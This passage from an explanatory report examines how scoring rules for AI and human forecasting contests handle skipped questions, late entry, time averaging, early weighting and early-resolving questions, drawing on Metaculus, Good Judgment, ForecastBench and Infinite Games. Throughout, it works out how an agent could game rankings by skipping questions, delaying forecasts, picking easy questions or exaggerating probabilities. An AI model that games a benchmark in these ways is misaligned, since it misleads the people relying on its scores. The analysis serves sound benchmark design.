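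The simplest fix for yes-or-no questions is to score a blank as a forecast of 50%. An honest agent with accurate beliefs never expects a Brier score above 0.25, the score a blank would get, so it has no reason to stay silent. An agent that knows it is overconfident does have a reason. For questions with more options, a blank is scored as an equal probability for each. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) gives the score of that forecast as 1 − 1/K for K options, summed over all of them, so a blank on a four-option question would score 0.75.

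Other organisers fill gaps with the crowd's result. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a competition that scored people on every day a question was open. Anyone who joined late received their group's median score for each day they had missed. This rule favours staying away for forecasters who are worse than the median and penalises it for those who are better. An entrant in the 2026 contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten hoped for a similar rule after skipping eight questions, some on US politics and some highly technical. The entrant had decided that beating the community was unlikely and couldn't quickly find a market to copy. If blanks count as community forecasts, skipping was sensible because it gave the entrant the crowd's accuracy on the hardest questions without the risk of doing worse.

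Giving blanks the worst possible score removes every reason to skip a question, since even an unresearched 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 instead of 1. But it makes scores much noisier. An agent that misses five questions out of 100 because its server is down adds about 0.05 to its average, which could be more than poor judgment would add. Agents will also submit 50% on questions they have not looked at, and those guesses enter any crowd forecast. The log score has no worst value, so the organiser must choose a floor, which determines the penalty for an outage.

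### Comparing agents on shared questions

Epidemic forecasters developed a method that needs no fill value. Teams in the US and European COVID-19 forecast hubs joined at different times and covered different places. Errors measured in deaths are smaller when few people are dying, so a team that forecast mainly in such weeks would look good. In the method described in *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance*, the evaluator takes each pair of models and divides one model's average error by the other's, using only the dates on which both made forecasts. A model's overall score is the geometric mean of its ratios, and below 1 is better. For example, a model with half the error of one rival and 0.8 times the error of another scores √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63. The evaluator can then divide this score by that of a simple baseline model.

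*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to 28 models, which each made between 9,660 and 15,460 state-level forecasts of deaths. A combination of all eligible models scored 0.61, meaning its error was 39% lower than the baseline's after adjusting for which forecasts it had made. The rankings held up when the researchers varied the number of forecasts a model needed to qualify.

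A model no longer gains by seeking out quiet weeks, because its rivals' scores for those easy weeks enter the same ratio. It can still gain by skipping forecasts where it is weaker than other models. If its method works in large states and fails in small ones, submitting forecasts only for the large states improves every ratio. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to software for such comparisons, warns that missing forecasts can affect an evaluation when they coincide with poor performance. It advises comparing only models that have submitted at least 50% of the forecasts, mainly so that their forecasts overlap. A stricter requirement would leave less room for choice, but Cramer and colleagues concede that entry criteria may exclude valuable methods built for only a few places or weeks.

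### Adjusting for difficulty

ForecastBench cannot rely on shared questions, because new models keep arriving after old questions have resolved. It gives each question a difficulty and subtracts it. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the result is

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

A market question's difficulty on the main leaderboard is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. For questions built from data series, ForecastBench estimates difficulty from everyone's scores, treating each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. Since March 2026, the leaderboard has converted the average adjusted score into an index, 100 × (1 − √average adjusted score), where higher is better.

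The adjustment removes the gain from simple flooding. If the agent matches a market forecast of 99%, its Brier score equals the question's difficulty, so it gains nothing on the market. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger say the method can fairly compare two forecasters who answered entirely different questions, but that confidence falls as the overlap shrinks. GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments), whose forecasts dated from July 2024, so the two were compared through other models that shared questions with each. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raised the same concern about overlap in April 2026, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has a stake in the result.

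The benchmark's own simulations support the method. Dominus reports that the method's rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true order of skill, compared with 0.81 for the peer score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score. But Dominus also found a bias in the live data. For each unit of added difficulty on market questions, as measured by the market's score, the average forecaster's Brier score rose by only about two-thirds of a unit. Subtracting the full difficulty therefore makes forecasters look better than they should on questions where the market is unsure. The difference between the most and least certain prices was 0.035, about twice the superforecasters' lead over the market.

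An agent free to choose its questions could use this by picking those priced near 0 or 100% under a raw average, and those priced near 50% under the adjusted score. The gain would be smaller for a strong agent, since the difference was only 0.013 among the 90 best entries. ForecastBench also leaves little room for the tactic, because a model must answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and any it misses count as forecasts of 50%.

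### Question choice as a skill

Some selectivity may reflect good judgment. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) added people's choice of questions to a statistical model of their ability. Good forecasters tended to choose more questions than bad forecasters did, and including which questions people chose improved the estimates of ability over those based on forecasts alone. *An IRT forecasting model* takes a related approach, estimating each forecaster's expertise and each event's difficulty together, because a forecaster's average score depends on which events they pick.

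The number of questions answered is a much poorer sign of skill for software than for people, because software can produce another forecast with little extra effort. If the count itself raised an agent's rank, operators would have a new reason to flood. Sempere and Lawsen accept that being selective can direct a forecaster's attention to where it is useful, but they see no reason to reward skill at finding easier questions. Directing attention matters less for a bot.

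There is little evidence that anyone deliberately seeks out easy questions. The clustering just above Metaculus's 30-question minimum looks like chance, because Metaculus seems to have tested its formulas on records that users had already built. There is no documented case of an AI agent flooding a leaderboard or choosing easy questions to improve its rank. The closest example is that several models copied the market's forecast on assigned questions when ForecastBench included it in the prompt. GPT-4.5 gave the exact market figure on 26 of 122 questions. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because ForecastBench and contests like CrunchDAO's give every agent the same questions and penalise blanks, so agents have little opportunity to choose.

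## Scoring every moment a forecast stands

An agent that submits its first forecast late has no forecast for the earlier part of the forecast window. Many platforms address this with a time-averaged score, which scores the forecast standing at each moment of the window and averages the results. An agent that first submits an hour before the window closes therefore gets credit for only that hour.

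### One question, scored continuously

Let p(t) be the standing forecast at time t, S the underlying score and x the outcome. If the window runs from 0 to T, the time-averaged score is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ S(p(t), x) dt.

Metaculus illustrates this with a question that is open for five days and resolves Yes. The forecaster makes a first prediction on the second day and revises it twice.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Average |
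|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing forecast | none | 40% | 70% | 70% | 80% | |
| Baseline score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 | +27 |

The forecaster submitted nothing on day 4, so the 70% from day 3 carried over and earned the same score again. The example uses whole days for simplicity, but the real calculation uses exact times, so a forecast that stands for an hour counts 1/24 as much as one that stands for a day.

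Suppose another agent waits until an hour before the close and submits 99%. That forecast scores almost +99 but stands for only one hour out of 120, so it adds about +0.8 to the agent's score for the question. An honest 80% forecast held from the opening has an expected score of +28. Submitting 99% another 179 times in the final hour adds nothing, because each copy stands for only 20 seconds. Time averaging therefore removes the benefit of flooding a single question with forecasts, though it doesn't stop an agent from seeking out easy questions.

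Revision also spares an agent from choosing between answering now and waiting for better evidence, as it would have to if it got only one forecast. With a standing forecast, it can answer now and revise later, and the early answer doesn't limit the later one.

### What fills the time before a first forecast

The organiser still has to choose a default score to include in the average for the time before an agent's first forecast. As with a skipped question, an agent gains by delaying its first forecast for as long as it expects to score worse than this default.

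Metaculus assigns a score of zero to the time before a forecaster's first forecast, and advises anyone who expects to score above zero to forecast as early as possible. On the Baseline scale, a 50% forecast scores zero, so only an agent with inaccurate beliefs has a reason to wait. On the peer scale, many honest agents will expect to score below zero, so they also have a reason to wait.

A tournament example from Metaculus (2022) shows how this can reward forecasting late. The question, open for four days in the example, was whether the Tokyo Olympics would take place in 2021. The score at the time was the natural log of the ratio of the forecast to the crowd's median, with zero for any day before the first forecast. Forecaster A predicted 10% on the first two days, when the median was 15% and then 25%, and 55% on the last two, matching the median. The daily scores were −0.41, −0.92, 0 and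 0, an average of −0.33. If A had waited until the third day to forecast, the average would have been 0.

To discourage this, the tournament also measured coverage, the share of the window in which a forecaster had a standing forecast. It set prize shares in proportion to average coverage multiplied by the exponential of the total score. Over the example's three questions, A's result was 0.66. If A had waited two days on the Olympics question, coverage would have dropped from 83% to 67%, but the result would have risen to 0.74, because the benefit of avoiding a bad forecast would have outweighed the penalty for lateness.

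Organisers could also decide which days counted towards coverage. If only the first two days counted, A would get 0.80 by forecasting from the start and 0.74 by waiting. Some tournaments opened with a hidden period, during which the crowd forecast was not shown. Metaculus reported that all of these tournaments had until then counted only the hidden period towards coverage.

### How Good Judgment scored late arrivals

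Much of what researchers know about skilled forecasters comes from the geopolitical tournament that the Good Judgment Project ran from 2011 to 2015 as part of IARPA's forecasting programme. In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) reviewed how 22 studies of such tournaments had scored forecasters. Nineteen averaged the daily Brier score only from each person's first forecast onwards, which does not remove the incentive to wait.

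The earlier worked question shows how large that incentive can be. If its window is divided into six equal parts, an honest agent's probability is 50% for the first three, 90% or 10% for the next two, and 99% or 1% for the last. The agent's expected average Brier score is 0.157 if it forecasts throughout, but 0.0099 if it enters only for the last part, because the average then covers only that part.

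The other three studies filled each missed day with the average score of everyone who had a forecast that day. Schuler and colleagues point out that delay can still improve a forecaster's score, because the group improves as news comes in and an absent forecaster shares in that improvement. Suppose the rest of the group forecasts the six-part question perfectly, while one slow agent could only forecast 50% until the last part. The slow agent's expected score is 0.210 if it answers from the start, but 0.157, the same as the rest of the group, if it waits until the last part.

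Good Judgment Open, the public site that grew out of the project, uses a different formula, called the Accuracy Score. According to *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020), the site subtracts each day's median Brier score from the forecaster's, averages the differences over the days with a forecast, and multiplies by the share of days covered. This is the same as counting missed days as zero. In the note's two-day example, two people each give 25% to an event that happens, one from the first day and the other only on the second. The early forecaster scores +0.5 and the late one +0.25. Lower is better, so the late forecaster ranks higher despite making the same mistake with an extra day's information.

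The 2020 note proposed giving every missed day the worst possible score. By 2025, Schuler and colleagues preferred to score a missed day as if the agent had given each answer equal probability, which is 50% on a yes-or-no question. This gives an agent a reason to submit a forecast as soon as it can do better than chance.

They then rescored the tournament data, covering 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions that were open for 112 days on average. Whether they filled the missing days affected the scores far more than how they filled them. When they regressed one score on another, the coefficients were 0.94 to 1.00 among the scores that filled missing days, but only 0.63 to 0.69 between those scores and the one that ignored missing days. Filling the missing days also changed some well-known findings. Probability training and working in teams were associated with better scores when missing days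 were ignored, but not when they were filled. Schuler and colleagues suggest that training and team meetings may have delayed people's forecasts.

### Why the weights must be fixed in advance

An organiser may want some parts of the window to count more than others. If w(t) is the weight on time t, the score becomes

Σ w(t) S(p(t), x) / Σ w(t).

If an agent can revise at every step, its forecast at time t appears in only one term of the sum, and that term has a fixed positive weight. Multiplying a proper score by a fixed positive number doesn't change which report is best, so the agent should report its current belief at every step. Metaculus describes the same idea by treating each second as a separate question, and the questions' weights must be equal or decided beforehand.

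The argument fails if the agent or the outcome can change the weights. If the average starts at the first forecast, the agent can give early days zero weight by waiting to forecast. Stopping the average when an event settles a question early makes the weights depend on the outcome, which is why Metaculus counts the remaining days up to the scheduled close as zeros.

Weights based on news coverage have a similar problem. Schuler and colleagues mention that an organiser could reflect when information arrived by estimating the weights afterwards from the number of newspaper reports or the spread of forecasts. They recommend fixing the weights beforehand because the score also sets the forecasters' incentives. A coup that happens will get more coverage than one that doesn't, so an agent could gain by moving its forecast away from what it believes and towards the outcome that would give the current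 day more weight.

### Infinite Games and its early weights

Infinite Games used strong early weights in practice. It ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants, called miners, in TAO tokens for machine-learning work. Its miners were forecasting agents, mostly built on language models, that answered questions on subjects such as geopolitics, crypto prices and company earnings. Infinite Games' set-up guide, *Becoming a Miner*, told operators to expect a request every three to five minutes and said that early, confident predictions would earn more.

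The system divided each question's window into n intervals, typically four hours long, and numbered them from j = 0. The weight on interval j was

w_j = exp(−n/(n − j) + 1).

For a question with six intervals, this gives:

| Interval | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Share of total | 34% | 28% | 21% | 13% | 5% | 0.2% |

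The last two intervals carry about 5% of the weight. On questions with many intervals, the last third carries about 2%. The Infinite Games README states that later predictions count more, but the formula beneath that sentence gives more weight to earlier ones, consistent with the guide. Most events also had a cut-off 24 hours before the resolution date.

A miner that sent no forecast in an interval received the worst possible score for that interval. In the original version, scores ran from 0 to 1 with 1 best, so a 50% forecast earned 0.75 whatever happened. Compared with submitting 50% without doing any research, a miner lost about 0.26 by staying silent in the first of six intervals and about 0.002 by staying silent in the last. Miners had no reason to wait, but a server failure lowered a miner's score most just after a question opened. Infinite Games later replaced the Brier score with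 a peer score and kept the weights and the penalty for missing forecasts.

Within each interval, the system averaged a miner's forecasts and scored the average. This stopped repeated submissions from adding weight, but honest reporting no longer always earned the best expected score. Suppose a miner reports 30% for two hours, and then news raises its belief to 90%. Honest reports for the remaining two hours would bring the average to 60%. Reports of 99% would bring it to about 65%, which is closer to the miner's new belief and has a better expected score. Scoring each forecast first and then averaging the scores would remove this incentive.

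Subnet 6, the part of Bittensor where Infinite Games operated, now hosts Numinous. CrunchDAO's published rules for its 2026 Numinous contest give no extra weight to early forecasts.

### Early weights or late weights

*Individual foresight* recommends the opposite of what Infinite Games did. Its preferred score gives day t a weight of t, so the last day of a 90-day question counts 90 times as much as the first. Schuler and colleagues reason that forecasting gets easier as information accumulates, so a late error is stronger evidence of poor ability than an early one. A forecaster who starts out right and ends up wrong was probably lucky at the start. They acknowledge the objection that early forecasts are more useful to decision-makers, and reply that only early forecasts based on real ability will help them consistently.

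Both schemes are proper, but they reward different behaviour. The table applies them to the six-part question and shows how much an agent improves its expected Brier score over a constant 50% forecast, with silence counted as 50%.

| Weights | Share on the last third | Gain from forecasting honestly throughout | Gain from answering only in the last part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite Games | 5% | 0.028 | 0.0006 |
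| Equal | 33% | 0.093 | 0.040 |
| Rising steadily | 52% | 0.137 | 0.069 |

Under all three, waiting never raises the expected score, but the weights determine how much an agent loses by waiting. An agent that ignores the first five parts keeps half of the gain with rising weights and 2% with the Infinite Games weights. Under rising weights, ignoring those parts may be worthwhile if each forecast costs money.

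Weighting early forecasts more heavily also reduces the reward for following the news. In this example, no evidence arrives during the first half of the forecasting period, which carries more than 80% of the Infinite Games weight. An agent that researched every development would score only 0.028 better than one that submitted 50% at the start and never updated it.

Weighting early forecasts heavily also makes rankings depend on guesses. Suppose the evidence at the opening supports 50%, and one agent says 40% while another says 60%. Both are equally far off, but their Brier scores on any one question differ by 0.20. Under the Infinite Games weights, the first two of six intervals alone would separate their final scores by 0.12. These differences cancel out over many questions, but a short contest may end before they do.

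Schuler and colleagues tested their recommendation in simulated tournaments, each with 200 forecasters and ten questions open for 90 days. Scores with steadily rising weights tracked forecasters' true ability more consistently than scores with equal weights. But the simulations assumed that better forecasters tend to start earlier, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the links between ability and behaviour. The assumption is doubtful for AI forecasters, whose start times may be unrelated to their ability.

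### The cost of constant updating

Every time-averaged score partly measures how often a forecaster checks the news. Metaculus concedes that someone who forgets to update may score badly from lack of time rather than poor judgement, but it kept time averages because they encourage updates and its users want accurate forecasts in real time.

For AI agents, the same effect favours operators who run their models more often. Suppose two copies of one model forecast the six-part question, which is open for 60 days. The first copy runs daily, and the second updates on the halfway news five days late. For those five days, the second copy's 50% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the first. If every day has equal weight, the delay adds about 0.013 to the second copy's final score, although both copies reason equally well.

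Costly updates can also weaken the guarantee of honest reporting, which assumed that the agent could revise at every step. Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of winning, and a scandal has a 50% chance of breaking halfway through the window. The candidate's chance falls to 30% if the scandal breaks and rises to 70% if it doesn't. To save money, an agent plans to revise only if the scandal breaks. Its opening forecast will then stand for the second half only if there is no scandal, so the report with the best expected Brier score is about 57%, not 50%. Revising on dates fixed in advance would restore the incentive to report 50%, because how long each forecast stood would no longer depend on the news.

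Metaculus considered a proposal to soften the penalty for joining late by weighting each question in a forecaster's average in proportion to the time forecast. If a forecaster averages +20 over 40 questions, then joins another halfway through and scores +20 at every moment from then on, time averaging gives +10 for the new question and lowers the overall average to 19.8. Under the proposal, the average would stay at 20. The change is fair to a busy forecaster, but it would also let an agent join every question near the end and keep a high average, as long as it could still beat whoever else was forecasting then.

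### When paying by date encourages more research

So far the agent has received evidence without effort. In *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, the comparison of date-dependent rewards with a single final report, each period of research takes effort.

In the model, the buyer cannot see whether the agent is working or what it has found. Each period of work may turn up one piece of evidence, and once it does, there is nothing more to learn. The contract offers a set of possible rewards at each date, and the agent can choose a reward only once. The reward it receives is between 0 and 1, depending on the outcome.

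The paper proves that, among the contracts that produce the most research, at least one never raises the reward while the agent has found nothing. If the reward rose, the agent could stop working and wait for the increase, or withhold an early discovery until it was worth more.

Falling rewards don't always improve on a simple scoring rule. The paper identifies three cases in which one report at the end gets just as much research:

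- Finding nothing tells the agent nothing, so its belief stays put while it searches.
- Any evidence it finds settles the question, as a leaked final decision would.
- Only one kind of evidence exists, such as a warning sign in a company's accounts.

Rewards that depend on the date can get more research from an agent than a single scoring rule applied at the end. This can happen when evidence may point either way without being conclusive, the agent's belief drifts slowly while it finds nothing, and there is enough time. Suppose an agent is searching company filings to forecast whether a takeover will fail, and evidence of any kind is slightly more common in takeovers that fail. Each empty search makes success look a little more likely, so the agent is increasingly tempted to stop and report success. A contract can keep it searching by lowering the reward for that report over time. A single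 scoring rule at the end can't do this, because an agent that had searched longer could still claim the generous terms meant for an earlier report.

The advantage can be narrow. In an example with ten periods, the date-dependent contract gets all ten periods of research when research costs between 0.041 and 0.049 per period, or about 4% to 5% of the largest possible reward. No single scoring rule can do this in that range. With only two periods, the two kinds of contract always do equally well.

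The result somewhat supports paying less for later reports, but it doesn't justify a curve as steep as Infinite Games used. The model assumes that the agent learns only by working and that the buyer doesn't care when the report arrives. On a live question, much of the evidence reaches every agent through the news, and an agent can wait for it without doing research.

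## Questions that can resolve before their deadline

Time averaging works well when everyone knows how long a question will stay open, but nobody knows this for a question such as "Will X happen by December?". If X happens in March, the question resolves Yes then, but it can resolve No only in December. If the organiser averages scores over the days the question was open, an early Yes leaves fewer days to average, so each day counts for more. An agent can exploit this by reporting too high a probability at the start.

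### Two periods with a 20% chance in each

Suppose a forecast window has two equal periods. The event has a 20% chance of happening at the end of the first period, a 20% chance at the end of the second, and a 60% chance of not happening. The honest forecast when the window opens is 40%. If the first period passes without the event, the honest forecast falls to 0.2/0.8, or 25%.

Let r be the agent's report in the first period and s its report in the second. The table gives the agent's Brier score under two ways of averaging.

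| Outcome | Chance | Average over the periods the question was open | Average over both periods, whatever happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in period 1 | 20% | (1 − r)² | ½(1 − r)² |
| Yes in period 2 | 20% | ½(1 − r)² + ½(1 − s)² | ½(1 − r)² + ½(1 − s)² |
| No | 60% | ½r² + ½s² | ½r² + ½s² |

Under the first method, the part of the expected score that depends on r is

0.2(1 − r)² + 0.1(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = 0.3(1 − r)² + 0.3r².

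Yes and No now carry equal weight, so the agent's best first-period report is 50%, even though it believes 40%. Reporting 50% in the first period and an honest 25% in the second gives an expected score of 0.225, which is better than the 0.231 from reporting honestly in both periods. Under the log score, the best first-period report is also 50%.

### Score truncation

The repair is to divide by two even when the question ends after one period, and to count the missing period as zero. The part of the expected score that depends on r becomes

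0.1(1 − r)² + 0.1(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = 0.2(1 − r)² + 0.3r²,

which is lowest at 40%. Honesty now gives an expected score of 0.195, and opening with 50% gives 0.200.

Metaculus calls this repair score truncation. Its example is the question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?". Without truncation, a forecaster could report close to 100% in the early years, when the question could only resolve Yes, and a lower probability near the end. As early as 2016, Metaculus' *New scoring system* announced the move to time-averaged scores and listed better treatment of early resolutions among the benefits.

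In a worked example from Metaculus (2022), a question opens on Tuesday and asks whether the S&P 500 will close above 4500 by the end of the week. The index does so on Thursday, so nobody can forecast on Friday. One forecaster gives 30% on Wednesday, when the median is 20%, and earns ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, for that day and zero for the others. The forecaster's score for the question is 0.41 divided by the four days from Tuesday to Friday, or about 0.10. Dividing by the three days the question was open would give about 0.14 and make the rule improper.

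The filler can be zero or any other value that the agent's reports cannot change, because it then adds the same amount to the score of every possible report. But the choice affects which questions are attractive. A Brier score of zero is perfect, so with a filler of zero, questions that end early improve an agent's raw average. On Metaculus's Baseline scale, an early end shrinks a good score. An agent that holds 90% from the opening of a year-long question earns about +85 if the question resolves Yes at the deadline, but only +8.5 if it does so a tenth of the way through. Sempere and Lawsen report that such small scores surprised new Metaculus users so often that the site added an explanation to its FAQ.

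### Weights that depend on the outcome

Any weight that differs between outcomes causes the same problem. Suppose an agent believes that Yes has probability q, and the organiser multiplies its score by a if the answer is Yes and by b if it is No. The agent expects

q a S(r, 1) + (1 − q) b S(r, 0).

Apart from a constant factor, this is the expected score of an agent whose belief is

q* = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

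Under a strictly proper rule, the best report is therefore q*, which equals q only if a and b are equal or the agent is already certain. In the two-period example, the first report has weight 1 after an early Yes and ½ otherwise. Its average weight is 0.75 when the answer is Yes and 0.5 when it is No, so q* = 0.3/0.6, or 50%.

Hoga and Lehmann trace this result for yes-or-no forecasts to a 1982 paper by Dennis Lindley. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) cites a similar proof by Gneiting and Ranjan for forecasts of quantities and applies it to extreme events. Evaluators can safely sort forecasts by what the forecaster said, but not by what happened. For example, if people check forecasts only after a crisis, a forecaster who always predicts one will look better than a skilled forecaster.

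Several plausible scoring rules break this condition. The table shows the weight each one puts on the first-period report, and the report that an agent with an honest belief of 40% should make.

| Rule | Weight after Yes in period 1 | Weight otherwise | Best first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both periods always count (truncation) | ½ | ½ | 40% |
| Average over open periods | 1 | ½ | 50% |
| Same, with weights rising as the square root of time | 1 | 0.41 | 53% |
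| Only the last forecast before resolution counts | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Scoring takes place after period 1 and drops open questions | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The square-root weights come from a 2020 note by Schuler and colleagues, which proposed a "Quality Score". The score gives later errors more weight and divides by the total weight of the days the question was open. An early resolution removes the heaviest days from that total, so the first days gain even more weight than they would under a plain average. Dividing by the total weight for the scheduled window would fix this.

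Scoring only the last forecast has a much larger effect. Suppose an agent can revise its forecast daily on a question with a year to run. Before the final day, a forecast will be the last only if the event happens before the next revision. The agent should therefore report 100% every day until the final one, then switch to its true belief. It gets a perfect score if the event happens early, and otherwise its 100% forecasts are never scored. Waiting until the cut-off to forecast, which works on a fixed-date question, would be risky here because the question may resolve before the agent has answered.

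Grouping forecasts by lead time has the same weakness if the organiser counts back from the actual resolution. A forecast enters the "one to two days before resolution" group either because the event happened a day or two later or because the deadline was near. A forecast made long before the deadline can therefore enter that group only if the answer is Yes. Counting from the opening or the scheduled deadline avoids this, since the agent and the organiser know those dates when the agent forecasts.

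### Leaving out unresolved questions

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov state that in Foresight Arena, the blockchain-based benchmark, "unresolved markets are excluded from scoring", so an agent's score is its average over the markets that have resolved by the time of scoring. This exclusion is harmless when every market in a round has a fixed resolution date and scoring happens after the last of those dates.

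Dropping unresolved markets rewards exaggeration when a market asks whether something will happen by December but scoring takes place in June. Suppose an agent believes the event has a 10% chance of happening by June and a 30% chance of happening by December. If the event happens by June, an honest report of 30% earns a Brier score of 0.49, while a report of 100% earns a perfect 0. If it doesn't, the market is dropped whatever the agent reported, so the agent loses nothing by exaggerating. Comparing the agent's score with the market price's doesn't help, because the same markets drop out of both averages.

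Participants may also be able to influence when scoring happens, because anyone can trigger the step that reads the outcomes once the deadline for revealing forecasts has passed. A participant who had exaggerated their forecast on a market that can resolve early might gain by triggering this step after that market resolved Yes, while other markets were still open. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov do not report anyone doing this, and their published results come from simulations.

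An organiser can avoid the problem by selecting questions for a ranking based on their deadlines rather than on whether they have resolved. A June ranking would then cover only questions with deadlines before June, including those that resolved early. This delays results, because a question with a December deadline that resolved Yes in January would not affect the ranking until the following year. Publishing a provisional ranking in the meantime would bring back the incentive for any forecaster who cares about it.

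### Good Judgment Open's participation rate

A large public platform used an outcome-dependent weight for years. In 2021, Sempere and Lawsen proved that the rule on Good Judgment Open and other sites run on the same software was improper. The rule was the Accuracy Score, which scales a forecaster's result by a participation rate, the share of days covered up to the resolution. The proof leaves out the subtraction of the crowd's score, which a forecaster cannot control. If the question opens at t₀, the forecaster starts at t₁ and the question resolves at t₂, the result is

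(1/(t₂ − t₀)) ∫ from t₁ to t₂ of (p(t) − x)² dt.

Early resolution inflates the participation rate because the divisor is the number of days the question was actually open. If a question scheduled to run for 100 days ends after 10, a forecaster who participated for all 10 gets a participation rate of 100% instead of 10%.

In Sempere and Lawsen's proof, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks. If it doesn't, it will not happen at all, and the question resolves No after a year. The forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. The expected score is

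0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p².

The forecaster's error counts in full if the answer is Yes, but for only two of the 52 weeks if it is No. A forecaster who believes the probability of Yes is 10% therefore does best by reporting 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74%.

The distortion can approach 100%, because the early part of the window can be arbitrarily short. Sempere and Lawsen consider a 1% chance that could materialise only on the first day of a two-year question, and give the best report as 99.86%. They reached that figure by mistakenly entering the belief as 1 instead of 0.01. The correct answer is about 88%, which is still far from the honest report of 1%.

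There is weaker evidence that forecasters responded to the incentive. Sempere and Lawsen give one example, a question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be Thailand's prime minister before April 23, 2021. They judged the crowd's early probabilities too high, as we would expect from the incentive, but did not think that forecasters had exaggerated deliberately. Forecasts can still become exaggerated if people treat their scores as feedback, or if those who happen to forecast high rise to the top of the rankings. With only one question, we can't tell whether these effects or ordinary misjudgment explain the high probabilities.

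The flaw could also affect what researchers concluded from such scores. The Good Judgment Project succeeded partly through "extremizing", which means pushing the crowd's forecast closer to 0 or 100%. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through the window and no chance after that. Under the participation rule, opening with 75% gives an expected score of 0.150, compared with 0.168 for an honest 60% (lower is better). Under an ordinary Brier score, the honest forecast would score better, at 0.240 against 0.263. Some of the apparent benefit of extremizing might therefore have come from the scoring rule, although Sempere and Lawsen subjectively estimate that the effect was small.

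Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem from an unpublished paper. It had raised the flaw with IARPA during the forecasting programme, but other participants voted against correcting it. Its in-house platform for superforecasters used a proper rule. Dividing by the question's scheduled length would fix the rule on the public site. Sempere and Lawsen call this change not truncating the participation rate, while Metaculus calls it score truncation.

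### Forecasters who prefer early points

Score truncation corrects the weights in the formula, but forecasters may still value points they receive soon more than points they receive years later. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on the site CSET-Foretell about a question on whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. A Yes would soon bring many points, but a No would take years to resolve and, in the forecaster's words, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

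Hoga and Lehmann model this attitude. Alice and Bob are playing a best-of-three series, and Alice has won the first game. A forecaster must say how likely Alice is to win the series. Alice can win it in game two or three, while Bob can win only in game three. The forecaster receives the score as soon as the series ends, and values a score received after game two at 1 + r times the same score received after game three.

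Let X be 1 if Alice wins the series and 0 if she doesn't, so that E[X] is the forecaster's honest probability. Let P be the chance that she wins in game two, and G the forecast. With the Brier score, the forecaster minimises

(E[X] + Pr)(1 − G)² + (1 − E[X])G²,

and the best report is

G = (E[X] + Pr) / (1 + Pr).

This equals E[X] if the forecaster is patient (r = 0) or an early Yes is impossible (P = 0). Otherwise it is too high. In the two-period example, E[X] is 0.4 and P is 0.2. A forecaster who values early points 10% more than later ones does best by reporting about 41%. One who values early points twice as much does best by reporting 50%. Averaging over open periods produces the same distortion, because it also doubles the weight of an early Yes.

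If the question asks whether Bob will win, the bias reverses, because the question can resolve early only as No. Some questions can resolve early as either Yes or No. For example, a question about whether a candidate will succeed a chief executive can resolve early as Yes if the candidate gets the job, or as No if the candidate dies before the decision. The direction of the bias depends on which early resolution is more likely.

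Forecasts of when something will happen also shift. Suppose an event is equally likely at any moment during a year, and the forecaster discounts later rewards continuously at a rate of 1 per year. Hoga and Lehmann's formula for this case implies that the forecaster should give a 62% chance to the first half of the year instead of 50%. An infinitely impatient forecaster should put all the probability on the earliest possible date.

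### The bias in Metaculus forecasts

Hoga and Lehmann tested the theory on Metaculus, which truncates scores but awards them soon after each question resolves. They sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions by hand. Of these, 775 had a fixed date, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 could resolve early only as Yes, such as whether Ukraine would sever the land bridge between Russia and Crimea before 2024. A further 197 could resolve early only as No, and the remaining 235 were ambiguous.

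The main analysis used 215,581 forecasts by 202 people, each of whom had forecast on at least 40 questions of both main types. Hoga and Lehmann compared each person's calibration on the two types, so that differences between forecasters would not explain the result. They also reweighted the questions by topic, because a quarter of the fixed-date forecasts were about elections, compared with about 3% of the others.

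They left out any question whose outcome might still have been unknown when they collected the data in August 2024. Otherwise, they would have kept questions about events that had already happened and lost questions about events that hadn't, which is the same mistake as dropping unresolved questions from a ranking.

The forecasts for fixed-date questions were close to the actual frequencies, while those for early-resolving questions were too high. The published regression coefficients give the following averages.

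| How often the events happened | Average forecast, fixed date | Average forecast, early-resolving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.1% | 15.1% |
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 57.7% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |

Systematic bias added about 0.011 to the Brier score on early-resolving questions and 0.002 on fixed-date ones. The gap remained when Hoga and Lehmann used only each person's first or last forecast on a question.

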